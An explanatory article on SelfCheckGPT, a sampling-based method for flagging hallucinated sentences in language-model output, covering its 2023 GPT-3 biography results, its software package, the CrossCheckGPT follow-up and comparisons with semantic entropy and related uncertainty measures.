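# The reception, limits and influence of SelfCheckGPT in hallucination research

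## How SelfCheckGPT works and what its authors found in 2023

SelfCheckGPT is a method for flagging likely hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements produced by a large language model. A user gives the model the same prompt several more times and measures how well the new answers agree with the first. A claim is probably true if the new answers keep repeating it and suspect if they contradict it. Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced the method in *SelfCheckGPT* in March 2023 and presented it that December in Singapore at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

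All three worked at the University of Cambridge. According to his CV, Manakul was finishing a doctorate there under Mark Gales that included work on hallucination detection. Adian Liusie was another of Gales's graduate students, according to the Machine Intelligence Laboratory's *Adian Liusie* page. Gales, a professor of information engineering, had worked mainly on speech recognition and language assessment, according to Emmanuel College's *Professor Mark Gales* page. In an interview with The Washington Post, which Data Center Knowledge reprinted, Manakul, a tennis fan, described encountering hallucinations when he asked ChatGPT for simple facts about Roger Federer. Some answers gave Federer five Wimbledon titles and others gave the correct number, eight.

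In early 2023 researchers had two established ways to check a language model's answer for false claims, and neither suited ChatGPT well. The first was to read the probabilities that the model had assigned to its own tokens, because a low probability is a warning sign. Manakul and colleagues illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentions Messi often will put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, so whichever one comes next has a low probability. But OpenAI's chat API returned only text, and in mid-2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* still listed token log probabilities among its missing features. The second way was to look claims up in a database, which requires a separate retrieval system and fails for any fact that the database lacks.

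SelfCheckGPT needs neither. It is a black-box method, meaning that it needs only the model's text output, and a zero-resource method, meaning that it consults no outside database or documents. Repetition stands in for the hidden probabilities. If a model puts nearly all its probability on "footballer", then twenty answers about Messi will nearly all make him a footballer, while twenty answers about John Smith will give him a range of careers. (Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues published a related measure, semantic entropy, in the same year, though its first version still used token probabilities.)

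OpenAI soon closed the gap in its interface. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), dated 20 December, explains how developers can get the log probability of each output token from the chat interface. After that, the case for sampling from OpenAI's models depended less on access and more on whether sampling works better than using the probabilities. The 2023 experiment is directly relevant to that question because Manakul and colleagues checked GPT-3, whose token probabilities were available.

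### The procedure

SelfCheckGPT splits the answer in doubt, called the main response, into sentences. The user then draws N samples, which are more answers from the same model to the same prompt. The samples have to vary, and how much they vary depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model takes the most probable token at every step, so repeated runs give practically the same text. At temperature 1, it draws each token at random, in proportion to the token's probability.

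SelfCheckGPT then compares each sentence in the main response with each whole sample. Each comparison yields a number, and the sentence's score is the average over the N samples. A score near 0 means that the samples agree with the sentence, and a score near 1 means that they do not. The passage score is the average of the sentence scores. A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% probability that the sentence is false. Because the method uses no facts from outside the model, a falsehood that appears in every sample will score close to 0.

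Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison. The most accurate, which they call Prompt, leaves the judgment to a language model, the scoring model. Its input is one sample, one sentence from the main response, and the question whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "No" as 1. Any other output counts as N/A and is worth 0.5. Writing x(i,n) for the value that sentence i receives from sample n, the score is

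Prompt score of sentence i = (1/N) × Σₙ x(i,n)

Suppose a sentence in the main response credits Federer with five Wimbledon titles, and the user draws five samples. The scoring model's verdicts are Yes, No, No, N/A and No, so the sentence scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.7. If the passage has three more sentences, with scores of 0.1, 0 and 0.2, the passage score is 0.25. In practice, GPT-3 and ChatGPT answered Yes or No 98% of the time.

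Because the question is whether a sample supports the sentence, a sample that never mentions Wimbledon should produce a "No", just as one with a different number of titles does. A true but minor detail that most samples omit can therefore get a high score.

The NLI variant uses a much smaller program in place of the prompted model. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. Manakul and colleagues took DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that others had already fine-tuned for this task. For each pair of texts it outputs one raw number per class. They dropped the number for "neutral" and turned the other two, e for entailment and c for contradiction, into a probability:

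P(contradiction) = exp(c) / (exp(e) + exp(c))

NLI score of sentence i = (1/N) × Σₙ P(sample n contradicts sentence i)

Leaving out the neutral class keeps the score between 0 and 1. It also means that when a sample doesn't address the point, its effect on the score depends on whether the entailment or contradiction value is larger. Under Prompt, such a sample should automatically count against the sentence.

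The other variants compare the responses in simpler or less direct ways. For each sentence in the main response, the BERTScore variant finds the most similar sentence in each sample, using a language model's numerical representations of words, and subtracts the average similarity from 1. The question-answering variant generates multiple-choice questions from the main response and checks whether the samples and the main response lead to the same answers. The n-gram variant fits a simple word-frequency model to the main response and the samples, then gives a high score to any sentence that contains a rare token. Only this variant's score can exceed 1.

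### The test on GPT-3 biographies

To test whether the scores reflect factual accuracy, Manakul and colleagues needed machine-written passages with known errors. No standard dataset existed, so they built one from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. They picked 238 articles at random from the longest fifth of its test set. For each article, they prompted GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) with "This is a Wikipedia passage about" and the person's name. They generated the main response at temperature 0 and then drew 20 samples at temperature 1.

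Human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences of the main responses. They marked 761 sentences (39.9%) as major inaccurate, meaning the whole sentence was made up and unrelated to the subject. Another 631 (33.1%) were minor inaccurate, meaning they were about the right subject but contained something false. The remaining 516 (27.0%) were accurate. Nearly three in four sentences therefore had an error, but this rate applies to GPT-3 and not to current models. OpenAI scheduled text-davinci-003, the GPT-3 model used, for retirement on 4 January 2024, a month after the conference.

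Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences, and the worse label was used when they disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for complete agreement), was 0.595 with all three labels and 0.748 with the two kinds of inaccuracy merged. The annotators evidently found it easier to tell whether a sentence had an error than to tell how bad the error was. The main results depend only on the easier judgment, because they count both major and minor inaccuracies as non-factual.

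For single sentences, the measure is AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a user flags every sentence that scores above some cutoff. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are non-factual, and recall is the share of all non-factual sentences that the user has flagged. Lowering the cutoff usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the curve plots one against the other across all cutoffs. The area under it is roughly the average precision. Manakul and colleagues computed it once for finding non-factual sentences and once, with the scores reversed, for finding factual ones. For whole passages, they computed the Pearson correlation between the passage score and the average human label, counting a major inaccuracy as 1, a minor one as 0.5 and an accurate sentence as 0. All figures below are multiplied by 100.

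| Method | Non-factual sentences (AUC-PR) | Factual sentences (AUC-PR) | Passages (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 27.04 | – |
| GPT-3's probabilities, average over tokens | 83.21 | 53.97 | 57.04 |
| GPT-3's probabilities, least probable token | 87.51 | 50.46 | 57.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
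| SelfCheckGPT, unigram (single-token n-gram) | 85.63 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.50 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Prompt | 93.42 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

Most of Prompt's score of 93.42 for non-factual sentences comes from the makeup of the dataset. As Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, the AUC-PR of random guessing equals the share of the class that one is looking for. Non-factual sentences make up 72.96% of this dataset, so random guessing would score 72.96, and Prompt adds 20.46 points out of a possible 27.04. For factual sentences, random guessing would score only 27.04, and Prompt adds 40.05 points to reach 67.09. That is still the more worrying result for anyone who wants to know which sentences to trust, because, averaged over the cutoffs, about one in three of the sentences that Prompt would have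 passed as accurate had an error in it.

For the same reason, AUC-PR figures from datasets with different error rates are hard to compare. Saito and Rehmsmeier give an example of a classifier that flags 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives. The same classifier has a precision of 0.6 when the two classes are equally large and 0.33 when negatives outnumber positives three to one. Another common measure, AUROC, avoids this problem. It is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random right one, and guessing gives 0.5 whatever the error rate.

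NLI and Prompt beat GPT-3's own probabilities in every column, but the simpler variants had mixed results. Scoring each sentence by GPT-3's least probable token detected non-factual sentences better (87.51) than the unigram, BERTScore or question-answering variants did, though all three did better on the passage correlation. Every variant used the same 20 samples, so the gap between BERTScore's 81.96 and Prompt's 93.42 is due entirely to how the samples were compared. In the Prompt runs, ChatGPT judged whether the samples agreed, but a different model, a version of GPT-3, had written the passages, so the "self" in the name applies to the samples and not to the scoring.

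When a model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can also run its text through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead. Manakul and colleagues tried this with Meta's LLaMA-30B. Their best correlation for passages was 35.57, far below that of even the weakest SelfCheckGPT variant.

They also ran a harder test, which excluded the 32 of 238 passages in which every sentence was a major inaccuracy and counted only major inaccuracies as positives. A passage that is wrong throughout is presumably easier to catch than a single invention in a mostly accurate one. In this test, Prompt scored 53.19 and GPT-3's average token probability scored 38.89, against a chance level of 29.72. Prompt still came first, but BERTScore, the weakest variant at finding non-factual sentences in the main test, came second with 45.96, just ahead of NLI with 45.17. Even Prompt was far from dependable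 on this version of the task, which is closer to what a user of a fairly reliable model faces.

### Limits that the 2023 paper conceded

Manakul and colleagues noted that their passages were nearly all about individual people, and suggested extending the work to places and objects. Biographies suit this kind of method because an invented birthplace or profession has many equally plausible alternatives, so the samples differ. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) compared results on WikiBio with results on AIME, a dataset named after an American mathematics competition. The NLI variant's ranking score fell from 74.14 on WikiBio, the same as in 2023, to 5.32 on AIME. Its AUC-PR on AIME was 87.64 for non-factual content and 17.45 for factual content. These add up to about 105, and the chance levels of two complementary classes always add up to 100, so the variant did hardly better than guessing; on WikiBio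 the sum is about 159. The Prompt variant, with the small open model Mistral 7B as the scoring model, kept more of its accuracy on AIME (92.15 and 45.31), but its ranking score also fell, from 74.46 to 17.19.

Besides the heavy computation that Prompt requires, Manakul and colleagues acknowledged in their 2023 paper that scoring whole sentences is a problem because a sentence can be partly true and partly false. "Federer, who was born in Basel, won Wimbledon five times" has the right birthplace but the wrong number of titles, and SelfCheckGPT gives it a single score that doesn't show which part is wrong. They pointed to work by Sewon Min and colleagues, also from 2023, that breaks sentences into separate facts and checks each one. The problem matters in Manakul and colleagues' own data, where a third of all sentences are labelled "minor inaccurate".

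## How researchers and open-source tools took it up, 2023 to 2026

In August 2024, the blogger npnkhoi wrote in an introduction to *SelfCheckGPT* that the paper had 300 citations. In October 2025, the site Awesome LLM Papers listed it with 151. Citation totals rarely fall, so the two figures probably come from different indexes, or one was out of date. Some indexes count preprints and others mostly count published papers, which affects citation counts in a field where most work appears first as a preprint.

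Even an exact citation count would mix very different kinds of use. A paper adds one citation whether it only lists SelfCheckGPT among earlier work, runs the code, reuses the labelled biographies or shows that the method fails. Software that borrows the idea adds none unless somebody writes a paper about it.

The method also got attention outside research. Manakul's CV lists coverage by deeplearning.ai and The Washington Post and a mention in a book by Chip Huyen, who writes about AI engineering. The Post article, as reprinted by Data Center Knowledge, credits the Cambridge researchers with showing that they could "eliminate" incorrect answers. This overstates their work, because they scored and ranked answers but didn't correct any. Manakul was more cautious, telling the paper that a real fix would probably take a way of training AI that nobody had yet invented, and that until then the problem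 could only be reduced by building systems on top of the language model. Google's search chatbot already had such a system, which ran an ordinary search in parallel and withheld any answer that didn't match the results.

In 2023, Zhang, Li and colleagues described in *SAC3* two kinds of hallucination that comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question can't reliably detect. One kind depends on how the user words the question, and the other on which model answers it. Drawing more samples changes neither, so they also rephrased the question and compared answers from other models.

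### The authors' package

Manakul opened an account on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, on 22 March 2023, a week after the preprint came out. His only project there is selfcheckgpt, according to PyPI's *Potsawee Manakul*. Safety CLI, a tool that checks packages for security problems, keeps the release notes. Version 0.1.1 contained only the BERTScore and question-answering variants, which turned out to be the two weakest at finding non-factual sentences, so people who used the earliest versions could judge the method only by its weakest variants. The n-gram variant came in 0.1.3 and NLI in 0.1.4. Prompt, the most accurate, came in 0.1.6, at first with open-weight scoring models such as Mistral and Llama. The next release added OpenAI's models.

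The variants can give very different scores for the same text. Context7, a service that produces machine-written summaries of software documentation, includes an example on its *SelfCheckGPT* page. The main response has two sentences about Michael Alan Weiner. The first describes him as an American radio host born on 31 March 1942. Two of the three samples agree, and the third describes him as a Canadian born in 1960. The second sentence names him as the host of The Savage Nation. No sample repeats this. One calls the show The Savage Country, one has him working at The New York Times, and one mentions no show.

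| Variant | First release | Score, birth and job | Score, name of show |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.1.1 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Question answering | 0.1.1 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Unigram (no upper limit) | 0.1.3 | 3.18 | 3.28 |
| NLI | 0.1.4 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Prompt, open-weight scoring model | 0.1.6 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, NLI and Prompt would flag the sentence about the show, while BERTScore and question answering would let it pass. A "SelfCheckGPT score" therefore means little without knowing which variant produced it. The sentence is also true, since Weiner hosted The Savage Nation under the name Michael Savage. Prompt's score of 0.67 is odd too, because none of the three samples supports the sentence, and three correct verdicts would give a score of 1. The scoring model must have either answered Yes once or failed to give a clear answer twice.

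Users found the scores hard to interpret. By about September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / potsawee/selfcheckgpt issues and pull requests*, they had asked what the two numbers in an example result meant, where to set the NLI threshold, how to combine the variants and whether the method was useful in the real world. One user's request for example code to compute the AUC-PR of SelfCheckGPT itself, like the repository's code for the probability baselines, was still open.

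Hugging Face's blog post *Automatic Hallucination detection with SelfCheckGPT NLI* offers some evidence on the threshold. In its test of the NLI variant, practically every sentence that scored above 0.5 was a hallucination. That cutoff is not necessarily safe elsewhere, because precision depends on the error rate. A detector can also reach perfect precision by flagging only a few obvious cases.

Development has since stopped, or nearly so. The last release on PyPI is dated 10 March 2024. According to Ecosyste.ms, an outside user contributed support for the API of Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models, around May 2024. Context7's summary includes the Groq option, so it was added to the code, but apparently too late for the packaged version. In January 2026 SourcePulse's *selfcheckgpt by potsawee* showed 571 stars on GitHub, a last commit a year earlier, and no new issues or pull requests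 in the previous 30 days. The same page describes the code as actively maintained, which contradicts these figures.

People still download SelfCheckGPT. In October 2026, its page on the download counter Pepy listed 53,846 total downloads and 628 in the previous 30 days. These numbers are rough, since a copy of the page from June listed a higher total, 55,686. They also include automated downloads by build systems, and one person can account for many, so they don't measure the number of users.

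### From flagging sentences to ranking models

Manakul had meanwhile moved to Bangkok, where he joined the company SCB 10X in November 2023 and worked on Typhoon, a Thai language model. In May 2024 he, Liusie and Gales returned to hallucination research in *CrossCheckGPT*, written with colleagues in Cambridge, in Bangkok and at Tsinghua University. SelfCheckGPT was designed to find suspect sentences in one model's answer, and CrossCheckGPT to rank several models by how much they hallucinate.

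The team warned that average SelfCheckGPT scores "may not be calibrated across systems", so they may not rank models reliably. A model that makes the same mistake every time can score better than a more accurate model whose answers vary more. The team instead compared each sentence with samples from other models, which they call evidence models, assuming that independent models seldom invent the same falsehood.

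Let x(i,n,j) be 0 if sample n from evidence model j supports sentence i, and 1 if it doesn't. Model j supplies Nⱼ samples and has weight ηⱼ. The score is then a weighted average:

CrossCheck score of sentence i = Σⱼ ηⱼ Σₙ x(i,n,j) / Σⱼ ηⱼNⱼ

The weights can all be equal, or they can depend on how consistent each evidence model is with itself. In that case the team computes them from Sⱼ, model j's average SelfCheckGPT score:

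ηⱼ = exp(−Sⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(−Sₖ/T)

The constant T controls how sharply the weights differ. If T is 0.3 and two evidence models have SelfCheckGPT scores of 0.2 and 0.5, the model with the lower score is more consistent and gets a weight of 0.73, while the other gets 0.27. The newer method therefore still uses SelfCheckGPT, but it will give too much weight to a model that is consistently wrong.

The team also tried a version with no samples, in which each evidence model looks for factual errors in the sentence and a judge model turns the evidence model's analysis into a 0 or a 1.

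For the main text experiment, ten open-weight models wrote biographies of the 238 people in the 2023 dataset. Eight of the ten also served as evidence models, supplying 20 samples each. The team compared the resulting model ranking with the models' average rank on ten measures from a public hallucination leaderboard. For single biographies, they compared the scores with those from an idealized check against the real Wikipedia text. The figures are correlations multiplied by 100.

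| Method | Ranking of models | Single biographies |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 66.46 | 74.06 |
| Evidence models look for errors, equal weights | 56.71 | 18.33 |
| Samples from evidence models, equal weights | 77.44 | 82.28 |
| Samples from evidence models, weighted | 82.32 | 81.78 |

SelfCheckGPT did fairly well here. Its ranking was closer to the leaderboard's overall order than that of any single leaderboard measure, the best of which reached 57.14. The weak result for looking for errors also supports the original idea, because the same evidence models were far more useful when they wrote biographies themselves than when they inspected ones they had not written.

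With only ten models, the gap between 66 and 82 amounts to a few changes in rank. But when the team repeated the comparison on separate subsets of the biographies, CrossCheckGPT did better on 90% of them, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁶). A bigger worry is that the models may well make some of the same false claims, because four were built on Llama 2 7B and four on Mistral 7B.

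Another problem with judging a strong model by the answers of weaker ones is that its answers may include true details that theirs lack. When the team added GPT-4 to the models under test, the correlation for single biographies fell from 82.28 to 77.23 with equal weights but stayed high, at 82.18, with the SelfCheckGPT-based weights.

SelfCheckGPT failed to rank models by how much they hallucinate when describing images. Nine models each wrote ten descriptions of every image in a test set called MHaluBench. CrossCheckGPT's ranking of the models had a correlation of 98% with the human ranking, and SelfCheckGPT's had −10%, which with nine models is no different from a random order. A lower average SelfCheckGPT score is therefore poor evidence that one model hallucinates less than another, though this result is little evidence of whether the method can find errors within one model's descriptions.

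Gales and Manakul continued in this direction with *SkillAggregation* (2025), written with Guangzhi Sun, Anmol Kagrecha and Phil Woodland. According to its abstract, the method combines the verdicts of several language models acting as judges and learns how to weigh them without being given correct answers. It gave the best results on most of the tasks they tried, which included TruthfulQA and a set of dialogues with hallucinations. By February 2025, Manakul's CV listed Thai and multilingual language models, reasoning and speech as his research interests, but not hallucination.

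### Different tests under one name

The SelfCheckGPT baseline in *CrossCheckGPT* differs slightly from the 2023 method, although Manakul, Liusie and Gales worked on both. It uses Mistral 7B instead of ChatGPT as the scoring model, drops the N/A verdict worth 0.5, and averages the scores for all sentences into one score per model. These changes make sense for ranking open models cheaply. But the baseline's 74.06 for single biographies isn't comparable with the 78.32 that Prompt reached in 2023, both because of the changes and because the earlier figure is a correlation with human labels.

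aiXamine, a Qatar Computing Research Institute platform for testing language models, has a test called *SelfCheckGPT* that departs further from the original method. It keeps the biographies and the comparison of repeated answers, but it draws the answers at different temperatures and splits them into factual statements before checking them. The splitting addresses the problem Manakul and colleagues had with partly true sentences. The change in temperature is harder to assess, because answers drawn at a low temperature resemble each other whether or not the model has learned the facts. A score from aiXamine therefore depends partly on the mix of temperatures.

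Adopters also tend to use fewer samples. Context7's machine-written summary recommends three to five, but this advice shouldn't be credited to Manakul and colleagues, who used 20 in their experiment. With three samples and only Yes or No verdicts, a sentence can score 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. One mistaken verdict therefore changes the score by a third, compared with 0.05 when there are 20 samples.

Companies that sell evaluation software have also taken an interest. Comet's tutorial *SelfCheckGPT for LLM Evaluation* presents the method as an alternative to two extremes, a single simple prompt to a judge model and an elaborate exchange among several models. The tutorial is evidence of interest among developers, but it does not show that anyone runs the method in a finished product.

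The name "SelfCheckGPT" sometimes refers only to the data. In *What is SelfCheckGPT dataset?* on Hugging Face, zhiminy asked the team behind a language model leaderboard about its "SelfCheckGPT" dataset, and the team confirmed that it was the set of labelled GPT-3 biographies. Because GPT-3 wrote the labelled passages, researchers can use them to measure how well a newer model spots GPT-3's errors, but not how often the newer model makes errors of its own. *CrossCheckGPT* avoided this problem by having each model write new biographies of the same 238 people. A user of the repository also reported possible errors in the labels in early 2024, and the issue was still open that September.

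## Semantic entropy and how it compares with SelfCheckGPT

Like SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy draws several answers from the same model, but it measures how widely their meanings vary. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, all at Oxford, published the first version as "semantic uncertainty" in early 2023, slightly before SelfCheckGPT. Manakul and colleagues cite it in their 2023 paper. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* that June, extended the method to newer models, longer answers and biographies.

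The Oxford group, OATML, also explained the changes in a blog post of the same name, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The 2023 code had token-handling bugs that made the early results "much worse than they would have been otherwise". The 2024 paper also changed how the entropy is estimated and added a version that works without token probabilities. Comparisons that use the 2023 code may therefore underrate the method.

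### Confabulation and how to measure it

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. A confabulated claim is fluent, wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D. They exclude errors with other causes, such as a misconception learned from training data or a systematic failure of reasoning. If a model makes such an error in every sample, both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT will give it a low score.

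Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Semantic entropy applies it to a language model's answers after grouping them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Entropy computed without this grouping is misleading because it counts them as two.

In the main experiments, the team drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" alone does not entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches. GPT-3.5 made the entailment judgments for these experiments. The last step is to compute the entropy over the clusters:

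Semantic entropy = −Σ꜀ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the total probability of the samples in cluster c, divided by the total for all samples. The team adjusted each sample's probability for length, since the extra tokens in a long sentence would otherwise make it less probable than a short one.

The discrete version replaces the probabilities with counts. If n(c) of the M samples fall into cluster c, then

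P(c) = n(c) / M

This version needs only text, so it is a black-box method like SelfCheckGPT. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well as the full one.

### The same ten samples under both methods

Suppose the question is how many Wimbledon singles titles Roger Federer won. Six of ten samples say eight, three say five and one says seven. The discrete semantic entropy is

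−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. With ten samples, the entropy can range from 0, if all the answers agree, to about 2.30, if no two agree.

SelfCheckGPT also needs a main response to compare with the samples. If the scoring model makes no mistakes, a main response that says eight titles scores 0.4, because four of the ten samples disagree with it. A main response that says five scores 0.7, and one that says seven scores 0.9. The semantic entropy is 0.90 in all three cases, because it is a score for the question, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores a particular statement. Someone deciding whether a model should answer a question at all may prefer a score for the question, but an editor checking a finished text needs scores for its statements.

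Semantic entropy depends on how the samples that disagree with an answer are divided among other answers, but SelfCheckGPT's score does not. If six samples give "eight" and the other four all give "five", the entropy is 0.67. If those four each give a different number, it rises to 1.23. SelfCheckGPT gives "eight" a score of 0.4 in both cases.

The two methods also define agreement differently. Semantic entropy puts two answers in the same cluster only if each entails the other, while SelfCheckGPT's Prompt variant checks only whether a sample supports the main response. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998. The year doesn't entail the full date, so semantic entropy put the answers in separate clusters and wrongly predicted a confabulation. With SelfCheckGPT's Prompt variant,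 a sample with the full date would support a main response of "1998", but a sample with only the year wouldn't support a main response with the full date.

### Biographies

A biography contains many claims, and two samples may differ because one covers the subject's family and the other covers their career. SelfCheckGPT has the same difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues deal with it by turning each claim into questions:

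1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three more times.
4. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim.
5. The claim's score is the average over its six questions.

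This version is closer to SelfCheckGPT because it scores a particular statement, with the original claim as one of the four items in every calculation. Its test for agreement is also looser: one answer must entail the other, and neither may contradict the other. The team attributed most of the procedure's errors to poorly targeted questions.

### The Nature experiments

The main experiments tested six models on five question sets, making 30 combinations. The sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, questions people had typed into Google, and simple maths problems. The models were three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct. The team withheld the background passages that came with some questions, because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. GPT-4 graded the answers.

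| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy, without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

P(True) shows the model its own sampled answers and some solved examples, then takes the probability the model assigns to its main answer being true. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage might be smaller with stronger models. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

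These figures measure how well each method finds wrong answers of every kind, including consistent errors that semantic entropy isn't meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat 0.790 as a lower bound on its ability to find confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a main category of error, because semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in principle detect other errors. This argument is weaker, because the classifier was simple and may have done badly for other reasons.

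GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people from WikiBio, the dataset Manakul and colleagues also used. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the two baselines. Discarding the claims it rated most suspect also left a more accurate set than the baselines did, until about 20% of claims had been discarded. Beyond that, P(True) was slightly ahead. With so few biographies and false claims, the test can't reliably separate methods with similar scores.

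One of those baselines is called "self-check", which is easy to confuse with SelfCheckGPT. It prompts GPT-4 to judge whether a claim is likely to be true, without drawing samples for comparison. Farquhar and colleagues did not test SelfCheckGPT, so their Nature results are not evidence that semantic entropy is better than SelfCheckGPT. They cite Manakul and colleagues only for the point that GPT-4 did not expose its output probabilities at the time.

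### A direct comparison on five models

Ou, Liang and colleagues compared 21 ways of measuring a language model's uncertainty, none of which was their own, in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (June 2026). They used trivia questions (TriviaQA), school maths problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks (HumanEval). The models either gave only an answer or wrote out their reasoning first.

Two methods called Deg and EigV had the best average rank over seven measures, one of which was AUROC. Both come from earlier work by Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun. They start from the similarity a(i,j) between each pair of the m samples, which an NLI model can estimate. Deg is the average dissimilarity:

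Deg = 1 − (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ a(i,j)

EigV is roughly a count of the distinct meanings, but it allows for partial overlap between them. It is the sum of max(0, 1 − λₖ), where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of the normalized graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the similarities.

For the ten answers about Federer, with similarities of exactly 0 or 1, EigV is 3 and Deg is 0.54. The average SelfCheckGPT score would also be 0.54 if each sample were used in turn as the main response (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9). Deg is thus closely related to SelfCheckGPT, but it scores the question rather than a single response.

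The table gives the AUROC for each combination. EigV is not included because its scores were within 0.004 of Deg's throughout.

| Model and task | SelfCheckGPT, answer only | Semantic entropy, answer only | Deg, answer only | SelfCheckGPT, with reasoning | Semantic entropy, with reasoning | Deg, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trivia | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
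| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, code | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, trivia | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trivia | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
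| Llama-3.2-1B, code | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trivia | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, maths | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3, trivia | 0.48 | – | 0.57 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3, maths | 0.68 | – | 0.68 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3, code | 0.41 | – | 0.41 | – | – | – |

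SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy are nearly even, with SelfCheckGPT having the higher AUROC in 13 of the 24 combinations that include both. On trivia, semantic entropy is ahead in five of the eight combinations, and the gap is never more than 0.05. SelfCheckGPT's big leads are in maths with written reasoning, where it is ahead by 0.14 to 0.17 on three of the four models. Semantic entropy's two-way entailment test may explain this, because two correct solutions that take different steps may not entail each other and are then counted as different meanings.

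Deg beats SelfCheckGPT in 21 of 27 combinations, though often narrowly. P(True) beats Deg on trivia with Qwen3-4B and no written reasoning, scoring 0.86 to Deg's 0.76.

In four combinations, both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy score below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to look less suspect than right ones. One is maths without reasoning on Qwen3-1.7B, which got almost every problem wrong. The other three are programming, without reasoning on Qwen3-4B and with reasoning on the two Llama models. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the margins of error on these scores are about 0.04 to 0.06, so most of them are compatible with guessing. On this evidence, neither method is much use for code.

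SelfCheckGPT also scored below 0.5 on trivia and code with DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five models. Ou and colleagues class semantic entropy as a method that needs token probabilities, which is presumably why they have no result for it on DeepSeek-V3. They could have used the discrete version, which does not need those probabilities. They do not specify which SelfCheckGPT variant they ran or how many samples it used, and the choice of variant made a large difference in 2023.

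### A comparison by the developers of a rival method

In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT against their own method, semantic structural entropy, which arranges the samples in a tree of nested groups and computes entropy over the whole tree. They also included kernel language entropy, an earlier generalization of semantic entropy by Alexander Nikitin and colleagues. It replaces semantic entropy's all-or-nothing grouping with degrees of similarity, so two answers that nearly agree add less uncertainty than two that conflict.

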